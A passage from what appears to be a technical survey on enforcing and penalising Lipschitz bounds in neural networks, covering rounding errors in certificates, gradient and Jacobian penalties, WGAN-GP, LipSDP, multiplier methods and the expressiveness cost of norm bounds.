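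An attacker can also enlarge the rounding errors. Murray added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST model and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding such a large number rounds away the last digits of the original values. The model still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified certifier certified 9,549 of them at a radius of 0.3, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those. The same manipulation of a CIFAR-10 model produced false certificates for at least 370 images, 7.9% of those certified.

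A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The network as the computer runs it therefore has no Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant of the exact network and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the certified radius. His certifier also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic with tracked rounding errors, which is orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions. It rejects every false certificate he had found. The stricter test lowers certified accuracy only slightly on all his models except the CIFAR-10 one, where measuring the actual rounding errors before deployment recovers most of the loss.

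## Penalties on slopes measured at sample points

The constructions above limit the slope at every input by restricting each layer. A designer can instead leave the layers unrestricted, measure the slope of the whole network at a sample of inputs during training, and penalise it. This works with any differentiable network and avoids the looseness of the product bound, but the samples never cover all inputs.

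### Input-gradient and Jacobian penalties

For a network with one output, the slope at x is the length of the gradient ∇f(x), the vector of partial derivatives with respect to the inputs. A classifier has one output per class, and the gradients of these outputs form the rows of its Jacobian J(x). Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, minimise

training loss + (λ/2) · average of ‖J(x)‖² over the batch,

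where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm. This norm is never smaller than the operator norm, so a small penalty at x implies a small slope at x.

Computing the penalty exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues estimate it with a single pass. They draw a random unit vector v with one entry per class, compute the gradient of v·f(x), and multiply its squared length by the number of classes. The average of this estimate over all v equals ‖J‖². For example, the Jacobian [[2, 1], [0, 1]] has ‖J‖² = 6. The estimate is 10 for v = (1, 0) and 2 for v = (0, 1), which average to 6.

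A single estimate is noisy, but the errors partly cancel across a batch. With batches of 100 images, Hoffman and colleagues got nearly the same results from one random vector per image as from the exact penalty. Compared with training without a penalty, training took about 1.3 times as long for a small MNIST network and about twice as long for a larger network on CIFAR-10. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) reports no loss of accuracy from using a random projection. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes a variant that uses random vectors in the input space and needs a forward pass instead of a backward one.

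The penalty also reduces slopes at images outside the training set. On the MNIST test images, it lowered the Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy stayed at about 99%. Weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights, lowered the norm to 4.6.

### A steep function with no penalty

Low slopes at the data do not limit the slope elsewhere. Take two training points, x = 0 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 1. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute

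f(x) = 100·ReLU(x − 0.495) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.505).

This function is 0 up to x = 0.495, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.505, and stays at 1 after that. It fits both labels exactly and is flat at both points, so the training loss and the gradient penalty are both zero, even though its Lipschitz constant is 100.

The straight line f(x) = x fits the labels equally well with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the lowest possible for an exact fit. But its slope is 1 at both points, so its penalty is λ/2. The other function has a lower penalised loss even though it is a hundred times steeper. A penalty only on slopes above 1 would be zero for both functions.

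Ordinary training can push classifiers towards functions that are flat at the data points and steep between them. Suppose a network is trained on x = 0 with label 0 and x = 1 with label 1, and predicts the probability of label 1 as sigmoid(k(x − 0.5)). Once k exceeds about 3, raising it further improves the fit and also lowers the slope at both data points. At k = 40, the slope there is below one ten-millionth, while the slope at x = 0.5 is 10. The logit, which is the raw score k(x − 0.5), has slope k everywhere, so penalising its slope at the data points also limits the slope between them. This may partly explain why *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* found it better to penalise the Jacobian of the logits than that of the probabilities.

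Sampling between the data points helps in one dimension. If the training program draws points uniformly between 0 and 1, only 1% land on the climb, and a batch of 64 misses it 53% of the time. But each point that lands there adds (100 − 1)² = 9,801 to a squared penalty on the slope's excess over 1, so training would soon flatten the climb. In an image space with thousands of dimensions, however, the lines between data points pass through almost none of the space.

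Penalising sampled slopes therefore reduces only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Even checking every point where data can occur might not be enough. Luo and colleagues note that the constant equals the largest slope if the domain is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Real data may fall into separate clusters. If the inputs fill the intervals from 0 to 0.49 and from 0.51 to 1, the function above has slope 0 at every input, yet its outputs at 0.49 and 0.51 differ by 1.

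### From weight clipping to the gradient penalty

The best-known gradient penalty comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, against a second network that compares generated images with real ones. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the Wasserstein GAN in 2017. Its second network, the critic, assigns each image x a score D(x). The critic is trained to maximise the average score of real images minus that of generated ones.

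Without a limit on its slope, the critic could increase this difference indefinitely by scaling up its scores. If the critic must be 1-Lipschitz, the largest possible difference equals the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the least work, measured as mass times distance, needed to turn one distribution into the other.

Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the limit by weight clipping, which resets every weight to the range from −c to c after each training step. This hard constraint is crude because the resulting Lipschitz bound depends heavily on the architecture and on the pattern of weights. With c = 0.01, a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has an operator norm of 5.12 if every weight is 0.01, but only about 0.45 if the weights are 0.01 and −0.01 at random. Over twelve such layers, the product of the norms is about 300 million in the first case and 0.00007 in the second.

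In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) trained 12-layer critics with the clipping threshold c set to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. In each case the gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. Clipping also wasted capacity, because critics trained to the optimum on small artificial datasets still computed very simple functions that missed much of the structure in the data. Most weights had moved to one end of the allowed range or the other.

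Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a soft penalty, and the resulting method is known as WGAN-GP. It adds

λ · average of (‖∇D(x)‖ − 1)²

to the critic's loss, with λ = 10. Each x is a random point on the line between a real image and a generated one. The penalty also applies to slopes below 1, because the ideal critic has a slope of exactly 1 along the lines that join each real point to its match in the optimal transport. Random pairs are usually not matched in this way, however. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) therefore recommends penalising only the excess, with max(0, ‖∇D(x)‖ − 1)², and reports that this makes training less sensitive to λ. Both versions need an extra backward pass to compute ∇D, and training then has to differentiate through that pass.

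With the same optimiser, WGAN-GP learned faster than clipping on CIFAR-10 and reached a better Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality. Gulrajani and colleagues also compared WGAN-GP with the original GAN loss on small ImageNet pictures, using 200 randomly chosen architectures. WGAN-GP scored above 5 with 189 of the architectures, and the original loss did so with 42.

Gulrajani and colleagues found similar problems with weight decay, which is a soft penalty, so the failure of clipping does not mean that soft penalties are better than hard constraints in general. Clipping and weight decay both act on individual weights, while the gradient penalty acts on the slope of the whole critic. This difference probably matters more than whether the method is hard or soft.

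### Why the penalised critic is too steep

A penalised critic does not approximate the Wasserstein distance exactly, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Suppose all real data sit at one point and all generated data at another, a distance d away. A critic with constant slope s between them has a score difference of s·d, so training maximises

s·d − λ(s − 1)².

The maximum is at s = 1 + d/(2λ). This is above 1 for every finite λ, so the squared penalty always leaves some violation, as in the earlier example with a single weight. With d = 1, the Wasserstein distance is 1, but λ = 10 gives a slope of 1.05 and a maximum value of 1.025. With λ = 0.1, the slope is 6 and the maximum value is 3.5.

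Milne and Nachman (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport*, solved the general problem for the one-sided penalty. In the notation used here, the optimal critic's slope at x is

1 + m(x)/(2λσ(x)),

wherever mass flows. Here m(x) is the amount of flow through x, and σ(x) is the density of the sample points there. The slope is therefore highest where much mass moves through a region with few samples.

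The optimal value is the cost of a different problem, congested transport, in which moving mass through a busy region costs extra. Milne and Nachman prove that this cost is strictly greater than the Wasserstein distance for every λ, unless the two distributions are equal. The gap shrinks no faster than 1/λ.

The difference may even help image generation. The gradient of a 1-Lipschitz optimal critic gives only the direction in which mass should move, while the penalised critic's gradient also reflects how much mass is moving. Milne and Nachman suggest that this could help explain why WGAN-GP performs well. However, a certificate that assumed a Lipschitz constant of 1 would be wrong.

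### Penalties on pairs of points

Another option is to penalise the difference quotient from the definition of the Lipschitz constant:

λ · average of max(0, |f(x) − f(y)|/‖x − y‖ − 1)².

This requires no input gradients, but Terjék (2019) reports in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* that it worked poorly with random pairs on anything more complex than toy data. He explains that random pairs fall far short of the largest violation. A short calculation supports his explanation. For two nearby points, the quotient measures the slope only in the direction that joins them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions a random direction typically captures about 1/√3072, or 1.8%, of the slope. A critic with a slope of 50 would usually give a quotient of about 0.9 and incur no penalty.

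For each x, Terjék instead searches for a second point that makes the slope between the two steep. The search starts with a tiny step from x in a random direction, computes the gradient of the change in output with respect to that step, and turns the step towards the direction of greatest change. This is a form of power iteration, and each round takes one backward pass. One round is enough in practice, so training takes about as long as with a gradient penalty.

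On CIFAR-10, the critic's gradient norm settled near 5 with this method, although the target was 1 and λ was 100. It also settled near 5 with the one-sided gradient penalty at λ = 0.1. The penalties restrained the slope but did not enforce the limit.

Bungert, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP*, use the largest quotient instead of an average. (Their method, short for "cheap Lipschitz training", has nothing to do with the image-and-text model of the same name.) The loss is

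training loss + λ · max of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖/‖x − y‖ over a set of pairs.

Before each training step, the program moves both points of every pair by gradient ascent to increase their quotient. It can reuse parts of the backward pass for this, so the ascent adds little computation. The program also raises λ while training accuracy is above a chosen target and lowers it otherwise.

Bungert and colleagues prove that, with the true Lipschitz constant in the penalty, the network approaches a constant function as λ grows. As λ goes to 0, it approaches the exact fit with the smallest Lipschitz constant, provided that an exact fit exists and the parameters converge. With the two data points from before and mean squared error, the best Lipschitz constant is 1 − 2λ for λ up to 0.5, and 0 beyond that. These results do not cover the actual algorithm, which uses only a finite set of pairs and may miss the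 steepest ones.

In one dimension, the pairs can cover the whole domain. Bungert and colleagues fitted a curve to noisy points from three short intervals between −4 and 4. An ordinary network oscillated strongly in the gaps, while CLIP, with pairs from the whole range, produced a smooth curve. On noisy images, with a target accuracy of 90%, CLIP raised accuracy from 71.8% to 78.0% for MNIST digits but lowered it from 25.7% to 23.3% for Fashion-MNIST clothing. It improved accuracy under adversarial attack on both datasets.

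### Comparisons with spectral normalisation

In 2018, spectral normalisation gave GANs a better hard constraint than clipping. Terjék compares it with the penalties on CIFAR-10, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of image quality for which lower is better. His pair penalty reached 12.96, compared with 18.86 for WGAN-GP and 21.70 for spectral normalisation. He took the last two figures from other papers, so differences in architecture and training may explain part of the gap. On large images of faces, the gradient penalty did better than his method, with an FID of 8.69 compared with 14.65, but the developers of the software used had probably tuned it for the gradient penalty.

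Terjék also compared the methods on a toy problem, in which small networks had to approximate a ring-shaped step function on a square as closely as a slope limit of 1 allows. With spectral normalisation, the slope stayed far below 1 everywhere, while the gradient penalty and the pair penalty came closer to the ideal slopes. This fits the earlier finding that spectral normalisation can leave the true constant well below the certified bound. Spectral normalisation also restricts the network over the whole input space, including inputs whose pixel values are out of range for any image. But it takes much less computation than any of the penalties, and its bound holds everywhere.

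### How far apart the lower and upper estimates are

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the largest slope at the training points and the product bound in networks that had trained without any Lipschitz control. One small network classified points in a two-dimensional square, where dense sampling is possible:

| Estimate | Value |
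|---|---|
| Largest slope at the training points | 135.8 |
| Largest slope at 1 million points across the square | 144.2 |
| Product bound | 389.1 |

If the dense estimate is close to the truth, a certificate based on 135.8 would overstate safe distances by about 6%. A certificate based on the product bound would be valid, but its safe distances would be 2.7 times too small.

The gap is far larger in deep networks. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the largest slope measured at 200,000 ImageNet images. It was already around 10²⁷ before training.

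Khromov and Singh argue that the constant that matters in practice, for inputs on or near the data, is close to the lower estimate. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the steepest slopes in a smaller network, ResNet18, and blended them in pairs. The distribution of slopes shifted upwards by less than a factor of 2. In six CIFAR-10 networks, moving the training images by an adversarial attack raised the largest slope by at most 4.5%, and lowered it in three of them. Sample size had a larger effect. A random 50,000 ImageNet images gave a maximum 21% below that of the full training set. Quotients between pairs of training points gave weaker estimates than slopes did. In a small fully connected network late in training, the largest quotient was 8.8 and the largest slope was 19.4.

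These checks make it plausible that ordinary networks are not much steeper near the data than at the data, but they provide little evidence about inputs farther away. They also do not show what happens when training directly penalises the sampled slopes, because training can then lower the penalty by moving steep regions to places without samples.

When training a small network, Khromov and Singh added a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the largest slope over the training set. The test loss improved, but the product bound hardly changed. A certificate computed from that bound would therefore have been almost as weak as without the penalty.

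## Penalties on a computable upper bound

Since a penalty on sampled slopes can leave the certified bound almost unchanged, the loss can instead penalise an upper bound directly:

training loss + μ·K̂,

where K̂ is a number that the program computes from the weights and that the true Lipschitz constant never exceeds. If the target was 10 and the network ends at 12, its certified distances are one sixth smaller than planned, but they all hold.

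### Penalising the norms of the layers

The simplest methods penalise the operator norm of each weight matrix. Spectral-norm regularisation, which Yoshida and Miyato proposed in 2017, adds a multiple of ½‖W‖² to the loss for each layer. For the earlier example W = [[2, 1], [0, 1]], a gradient step of size 0.1 on this term lowers the largest singular value from 2.288 to 2.059 and leaves the other at 0.874. A weight-decay step of the same size would also lower the smaller one, to 0.787.

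*The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks* (2019) argues for penalising the product of the norms instead of each norm separately. With one hidden neuron and weights w₁ and w₂, the product bound is |w₁w₂|. Limiting each weight to 1 excludes w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, although their product is 1. Allowing such weights adds new functions for tanh but not for ReLU, where multiplying one layer (with its biases) by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged.

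The paper tests both penalties on a small ReLU network trained on the Boston housing data. The product penalty gave the lowest validation error at every level of input noise. However, the layer norms listed for that network multiply to 12.31, compared with 10.01 for the network without any penalty, so a smaller upper bound cannot explain the improvement.

### The Parseval penalty

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, use a penalty that moves all singular values towards 1. Brau and colleagues write it as

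(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖²,

with the Frobenius norm. Its gradient is 2βW(WᵀW − I), so a gradient step with learning rate α is

W ← W − 2αβ·W(WᵀW − I).

For α = β = ½, the update becomes W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which is the Björck iteration used in orthogonal layers. Three iterations raise a singular value of 0.5 to 0.688, then 0.869, then 0.975.

The hard and soft methods can therefore use the same iteration. An orthogonal layer runs it inside the forward pass and computes its output with the result. A Parseval network computes its output with W itself and applies the iteration during training, where every step also moves W to reduce the training loss. Suppose that the training loss alone would raise a singular value s at a constant rate of 1. The penalty balances this when 2βs(s² − 1) = 1, which gives s = 1.19 for β = 1 and 1.02 for β = 10. Over ten such layers, the product bound would be about 5.8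 for β = 1 and 1.27 for β = 10.

Running the iteration to convergence after each weight update would take too much computation. Brau and colleagues note that only a few steps are practical, so the matrices end up close to orthogonal, but their norms are not strictly bounded. To get a certificate, the designer then has to compute upper bounds on the norms of the final matrices, for example with Gram iteration.

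### Why the product bound is loose

Kuang and colleagues give an extreme example of a loose product bound:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The two weights multiply to a bound of 10⁶. But y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive, z is always 0, and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. The product bound is loose here because it does not depend on the range of the first layer's outputs.

The product bound does not depend on the biases either. For example, a network can have 100 hidden neurons that each compute ReLU(x + b), and an output layer that adds half of them and subtracts the other half. Both weight matrices have norm √100 = 10, so the product bound is 100. If all the biases are 1, the neurons cancel and the true constant is 0. If the added neurons have bias −1 and the subtracted ones have bias 1, the slope between x = −1 and x = 1 is −50. Any method that uses only the weights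 must give both networks the same bound, which must be at least 50 to hold for the second. The overestimate can multiply from layer to layer.

Rescaling a single neuron also changes the bound. The network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) has a product bound of √2, which is also its true Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weight by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged but raises the bound to about 1,000.

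This freedom also lets a penalty tighten the bound, because many settings of the weights compute the same function and the penalty favours those with a low bound. Kuang and colleagues prove this for a deep network without activations that has to compute the identity. For example, the layers diag(10, 1) and diag(0.1, 1) multiply to the identity but have a product bound of 10. The bound reaches its minimum, 1, exactly when every layer is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, and it then equals the true constant. They have no such theorem for nonlinear networks, but they cite Leino and colleagues, who developed the GloRo classifiers and observed that a product bound became tight during training that penalised it. In the example with ReLU(1000x), the training loss has no gradient with respect to either weight, so it would not counteract a penalty that shrinks them.

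### A tighter bound from semidefinite programming

LipSDP, the convex optimisation method from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, gives a tighter bound than the product. It relies on activations that never decrease and have slopes of at most 1, such as ReLU and tanh. If the input of such a neuron changes by Δv, its output changes by some Δh that has the same sign and is no larger, so

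Δh(Δv − Δh) ≥ 0.

LipSDP multiplies this inequality by a non-negative weight for each neuron and adds the results. It then looks for weights that make L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² at least as large as the sum for all possible changes. With such weights, the difference is never negative, so L is a valid Lipschitz bound.

The tanh network from the beginning shows how this works. Both hidden neurons receive the change −Δx, and Δy = Δh₂ − Δh₁. With a weight of 2 for each neuron,

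(Δx)² − (Δy)² = 2Δh₁(−Δx − Δh₁) + 2Δh₂(−Δx − Δh₂) + (Δx + Δh₁ + Δh₂)².

No term on the right can be negative, which again proves a bound of 1. In larger networks, finding the best weights is a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns must have no positive eigenvalues.

The original paper also proposed a more accurate variant. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved it with this same tanh network. The variant assumes that the inequality also holds for differences between two neurons:

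(Δh₁ − Δh₂)·((Δv₁ − Δv₂) − (Δh₁ − Δh₂)) ≥ 0.

Here Δv₁ = Δv₂, so the assumption would imply that Δh₁ = Δh₂ and that the output never changes. The variant would then accept any L above 0 as a bound. The assumption fails because the biases put the two neurons at different points on the tanh curve.

Using the correct version in training is harder than penalising a product of norms, because the program must solve a semidefinite program along the way. Pauli and colleagues keep two copies of the weights, W and W̄, and repeat three steps:

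1. Gradient descent on W reduces the training loss plus a term that keeps W close to W̄.
2. A solver chooses W̄ and L to minimise μL² plus a similar term that keeps W̄ close to W, subject to the LipSDP condition.
3. A set of multipliers changes in proportion to the remaining difference between W and W̄, which brings the copies closer together in the next round.

The same scheme can impose a hard constraint. If the designer fixes L and drops μL² from the second step, W̄ satisfies the bound after every round, but the other copy of the weights may not. The two copies agree once the procedure converges, but Pauli and colleagues do not prove that it does, because the training loss is not convex. They also fix the neuron weights in advance, for example by running LipSDP on an ordinarily trained network, which makes the bound looser than it could be.

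Kuang and colleagues tested how much of the advantage of semidefinite bounds comes from rescaling neurons, which LipSDP does implicitly. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons, the product bound was 26.78. ECLipsE, which solves the LipSDP condition one layer at a time, lowered it to 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Searching for the best rescaling and then taking the product gave 21.94 in 31 seconds, which is just over half the improvement in about a tenth of the time. They add that the remaining gap nearly vanishes in other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser.

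### A cosine-sine network with an adjustable penalty

Kuang and colleagues conclude that the product bound is good enough if the architecture and the training both work to keep it tight. Their activation, the pair (cos x, sin x), has no flat regions, so it rules out dead neurons like the one in the ReLU(1000x) example. It also makes hidden biases unnecessary, since

sin(x + b) = sin b · cos x + cos b · sin x.

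The function sin x + sin(x + π), for instance, is 0 everywhere, but a network that computes it with sine neurons and biases has a product bound of 2. If the function is written in terms of cos x and sin x instead, both coefficients are 0, and so is the bound. Each neuron also has a trainable scale r, which turns the pair into (r cos(x/r), r sin(x/r)). Changing r changes the function but not the bound.

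To reach a target L*, the training program minimises the loss plus μK̂, where K̂ is the product bound, and updates the coefficient every 200 steps:

μ ← μ·K̂/L*.

When K̂ is 50% above the target L*, μ grows by 50%; when K̂ is half the target, μ halves. It stops changing only when K̂ equals L*. The earlier problem, with loss (w − 3)² and requirement w ≤ 1, shows the typical behaviour. If we start from μ = 1 and fully minimise (w − 3)² + μw before each update, w takes the values 2.5, 1.75, 0.81, 1.22, 0.83 and 1.20, slowly approaching 1 from both sides. In the real experiments, K̂ also moved back and forth across the target.

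Kuang and colleagues trained small MNIST classifiers, with 100 neurons per hidden layer, at ten target bounds. They compared their method with Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL, which satisfy the target by construction. The table gives the training loss in millionths. For the two penalty methods (the last two columns), the loss is averaged only over steps at which K̂ was within the target.

| Target | Sandwich | AOL | CPL | SLL | ReLU with penalty | Cosine-sine with penalty |
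|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 440 | 16,600 | 305 | 395 | 3,300 | 548 |
| 12.9 | 136 | 9,520 | 98.2 | 131 | 1,100 | 148 |
| 16.7 | 41.7 | 4,600 | 31.6 | 48.0 | 322 | 36.6 |
| 21.5 | 9.85 | 2,100 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 83.9 | 8.97 |
| 27.8 | 4.86 | 796 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 20.4 | 1.70 |
| 35.9 | 1.94 | 249 | 4.57 | 10.4 | 4.70 | 0.409 |
| 46.4 | 0.802 | 82.8 | 3.60 | 6.74 | 0.928 | 0.207 |
| 59.9 | 0.194 | 24.5 | 1.33 | 7.04 | 0.181 | 0.0321 |
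| 77.4 | 0.0423 | 12.2 | 1.33 | 4.83 | 0.0405 | 0.0154 |
| 100 | 0.0209 | 5.51 | 0.293 | 2.35 | 0.0152 | 0.0084 |

The cosine-sine network has the lowest loss at the seven largest targets. CPL has the lowest loss at the three smallest, and Sandwich and SLL also have lower loss than the cosine-sine network at 10 and 12.9.

The column for ReLU with the same penalty separates the effect of the penalty from that of the activation. At targets of about 60 and above, the penalised ReLU network does slightly better than Sandwich, so the penalty alone makes the plain product bound competitive there. At a target of 10, its loss is 7.5 times Sandwich's. Changing the activation lowers the loss by a factor of 6 at a target of 10, 12 at 27.8 and 1.8 at 100, and it lowers the loss at every other target too, so the activation matters much more for tight bounds than for loose ones.

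These differences hardly affect the predictions. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every target, and the training loss was already a few millionths or less, so reducing it further would gain little on MNIST. The experiment shows which method best fits the training data under a given bound, but only for small networks on an easy task. One run also shows that a penalty does not guarantee that the final network meets its target. With a target of 77.43, the final cosine-sine network had a bound of 77.60, which is 0.23% too high. The certificate for 77.60 is valid, but a designer who needed 77.43 would have to return to an earlier version of the network or train further.

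The other test used autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Their Lipschitz constant was limited to 1, which is also the Lipschitz constant of principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method. The table shows the mean squared error per pixel on the MNIST training images, in thousandths.

| Numbers kept per image | PCA | CPL | ReLU with penalty | Cosine-sine with penalty |
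|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.87 | 37.87 | 37.87 | 33.37 |
| 16 | 27.29 | 27.30 | 28.29 | 22.66 |
| 32 | 17.24 | 17.25 | 19.09 | 13.28 |
| 64 | 9.29 | 9.29 | 10.61 | 7.03 |
| 128 | 4.29 | 4.27 | 6.02 | 3.38 |

The cosine-sine network improved on PCA by 12% to 24%, and the errors on test images were similar. SLL, CPL and a network with the MaxMin activation matched PCA, while Sandwich and AOL did worse. The penalised ReLU network never beat PCA, so the gain comes from the activation or from its combination with the penalty.

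The result comes from a single random seed. The limit of 1 applies to distances in coordinates that each network learns during training, with no restriction on how distorted those coordinates become. In pixel distance, an autoencoder could therefore amplify some changes by a factor much greater than 1.

Kuang and colleagues also searched for pairs of inputs with the largest possible ratio of output distance to input distance. For the cosine-sine autoencoders, they found ratios between 0.52 and 0.76, with certified bounds of 0.97 to 0.99, so the certified bounds were at most 1.9 times the true Lipschitz constants. A network that sorts all the neurons in each hidden layer had even tighter bounds, but its reconstructions were no better than PCA's.

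### Fixed coefficients or multipliers

The adjustable μ is a version of what Ramirez and colleagues recommend for any strict requirement in deep learning. The designer states the bound, and the program searches for the coefficient, which is then called a multiplier. The simplest rule is

μ ← max(0, μ + η(K̂ − L*)),

where η is a step size. In the one-weight problem, with η = 1 and a start at μ = 0, the weight takes the values 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. It approaches 1 while μ approaches 4, the Lagrange multiplier.

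Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed penalty coefficients with a multiplier updated during training, using a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They took 20 values spread over six orders of magnitude and used each once as a fixed coefficient and once as a step size for the multiplier. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average within one percentage point of 70%, but none of the fixed coefficients did. At the target, the multiplier method reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed coefficient that came closest. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a suitable coefficient.

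*Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) had earlier made the same case for networks with a limited share of nonzero weights. When Ramirez and colleagues replicated one of its experiments, they needed seven training runs to find a coefficient that met a 50% limit. A multiplier method can meet the limit in one run. In their timings, updating the multiplier made training 2% to 5% slower.

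Their other argument is about accountability. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas raising L* from 10 to 12 is a visible change that someone can question.

Ramirez and colleagues also discuss objections to constraints. A penalty may suit the problem better if nobody needs a particular threshold, for instance when the aim is just a smoother function. Estimates from small batches can make the multiplier noisy, and a constraint met in training may fail on new data. The last two problems affect constraints on sampled slopes but not K̂, which depends only on the weights. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) reports a related failure in fitting increasing functions, where the penalty on a grid of points fell to zero while the function still decreased between those points.

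Convergence is a more serious problem. The simple multiplier rule does not converge in the earlier example with cos x and sin x. Ramirez and colleagues recover the right solution with damped updates, which add more settings to tune. According to *CG4AI* (2026), however, earlier theoretical work showed that multiplier methods can nearly satisfy the constraints and nearly reach the best achievable loss when a network has many more parameters than it needs.

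Fixed coefficients can also work better than the general argument implies. *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints* (2026) finds that a moderate squared penalty can be enough when the true multipliers are small, that is, when enforcing the constraint raises the loss only slightly. If the one-weight loss were (w − 1.1)² instead of (w − 3)², the multiplier would be 0.2 instead of 4, and a squared penalty with coefficient 9 would leave w at 1.01 instead of 1.2.

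Another option is to raise the coefficient in stages. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) did this on an MNIST task that combined classification with a limit on each image's reconstruction error. Many starting values and growth rates gave good accuracy and satisfied most of the constraints, and only extreme ones failed.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing a constraint directly whenever its structure allows. For norm bounds, this would often mean using neither penalties nor multipliers, because 1-Lipschitz layers directly enforce a bound on each layer. A multiplier is more useful when the designer wants to limit the product of the layer norms without constraining each layer individually.

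### Whether a best network exists

All these methods search for a network with the lowest loss, but such a network may not exist. The loss could keep falling towards a limit that no network of the given size reaches, while the weights grow without bound. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, prove that a network with the lowest classification loss does exist under a limit on the true Lipschitz constant, if the networks have one hidden layer with any fixed number of ReLU neurons and the inputs come from a bounded, connected region. The same holds for minimising cross-entropy plus λ times the Lipschitz constant, provided that both classes occur in the data.

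The proof relies on closedness. If a sequence of one-hidden-layer networks of fixed size converges and the limit has no jumps, the limit is also a network of that size. With two hidden layers this fails. Martinet and Bungert refined a counterexample that the AI model Claude had found, with four neurons in the first hidden layer and six in the second. Two of the first-layer neurons compute

ReLU(x₁ − 1 + 2εx₂) and ReLU(x₁ − 2 + εx₂).

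Where both neurons are active, their difference is 1 + εx₂. The second layer can subtract 1 and divide by ε to recover x₂, even though no first-layer neuron computes x₂ separately. As ε shrinks, the networks converge to a function that requires a fifth first-layer neuron. The networks' slopes stay bounded, but some second-layer weights grow like 1/ε.

Martinet and Bungert use this to prove that Sobolev training, which fits both the values and the slopes of a target function, can lack a minimiser. They do not prove the same for problems with a Lipschitz limit or penalty, so whether those problems have a minimiser with two hidden layers remains an open question.

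A limit on the product bound avoids the problem. In the counterexample, the networks' product bound is above 1,000 at ε = 0.001 and grows to infinity as ε shrinks to 0. More generally, rescaling can give all layers of a ReLU network the same norm, so a limit on the product also limits every weight matrix. On a bounded set of inputs, the hidden biases can stay bounded too. Martinet and Bungert cite an earlier proof that ReLU networks with bounded parameters form a closed set at any depth. A best network under a limit on the product bound therefore exists for a loss such as cross-entropy when the data contain both classes.

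## What a norm bound costs in expressiveness

Limiting the norms of a network's layers can worsen its fit in three ways. The limit excludes functions steeper than the bound, as intended. If the bound is 10, for example, the best fit to y = 50x between −1 and 1 is y = 10x, which is off by 40 at both ends. The limit can also exclude functions that respect the bound but that the layers can't compute within their own limits. And even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. The first effect is the same for any method, hard or soft, that keeps the true Lipschitz constant at or below 10. The other two depend on the architecture.

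### The absolute value

The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1. A ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A two-layer ReLU network computes |x| with weights 1 and −1 in the first layer and 1 and 1 in the second. Each layer has norm √2, so the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is 2. Dividing each layer by its norm gives a network that computes |x|/2 instead.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot represent |x| if both layers have norm at most 1 (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2023, *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions Using Deep Spline Neural Networks*). A hidden neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight u changes the slope of the output by |uw| at its kink. Under the norm bound, the changes from all neurons add up to at most 1. The slope can therefore go from −½ to ½ or from 0 to 1, but |x| needs a change of 2, from −1 to 1.

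Adding layers does not make an exact representation possible. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) consider networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations are elementwise, nondecreasing and 1-Lipschitz. They prove that such a network is linear if it has one output and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. Backpropagation cannot lengthen the gradient in these networks, so a gradient of length 1 at the input must have kept that length through every layer. With ReLU, this requires every neuron that affects the output to be active, which makes the network linear.

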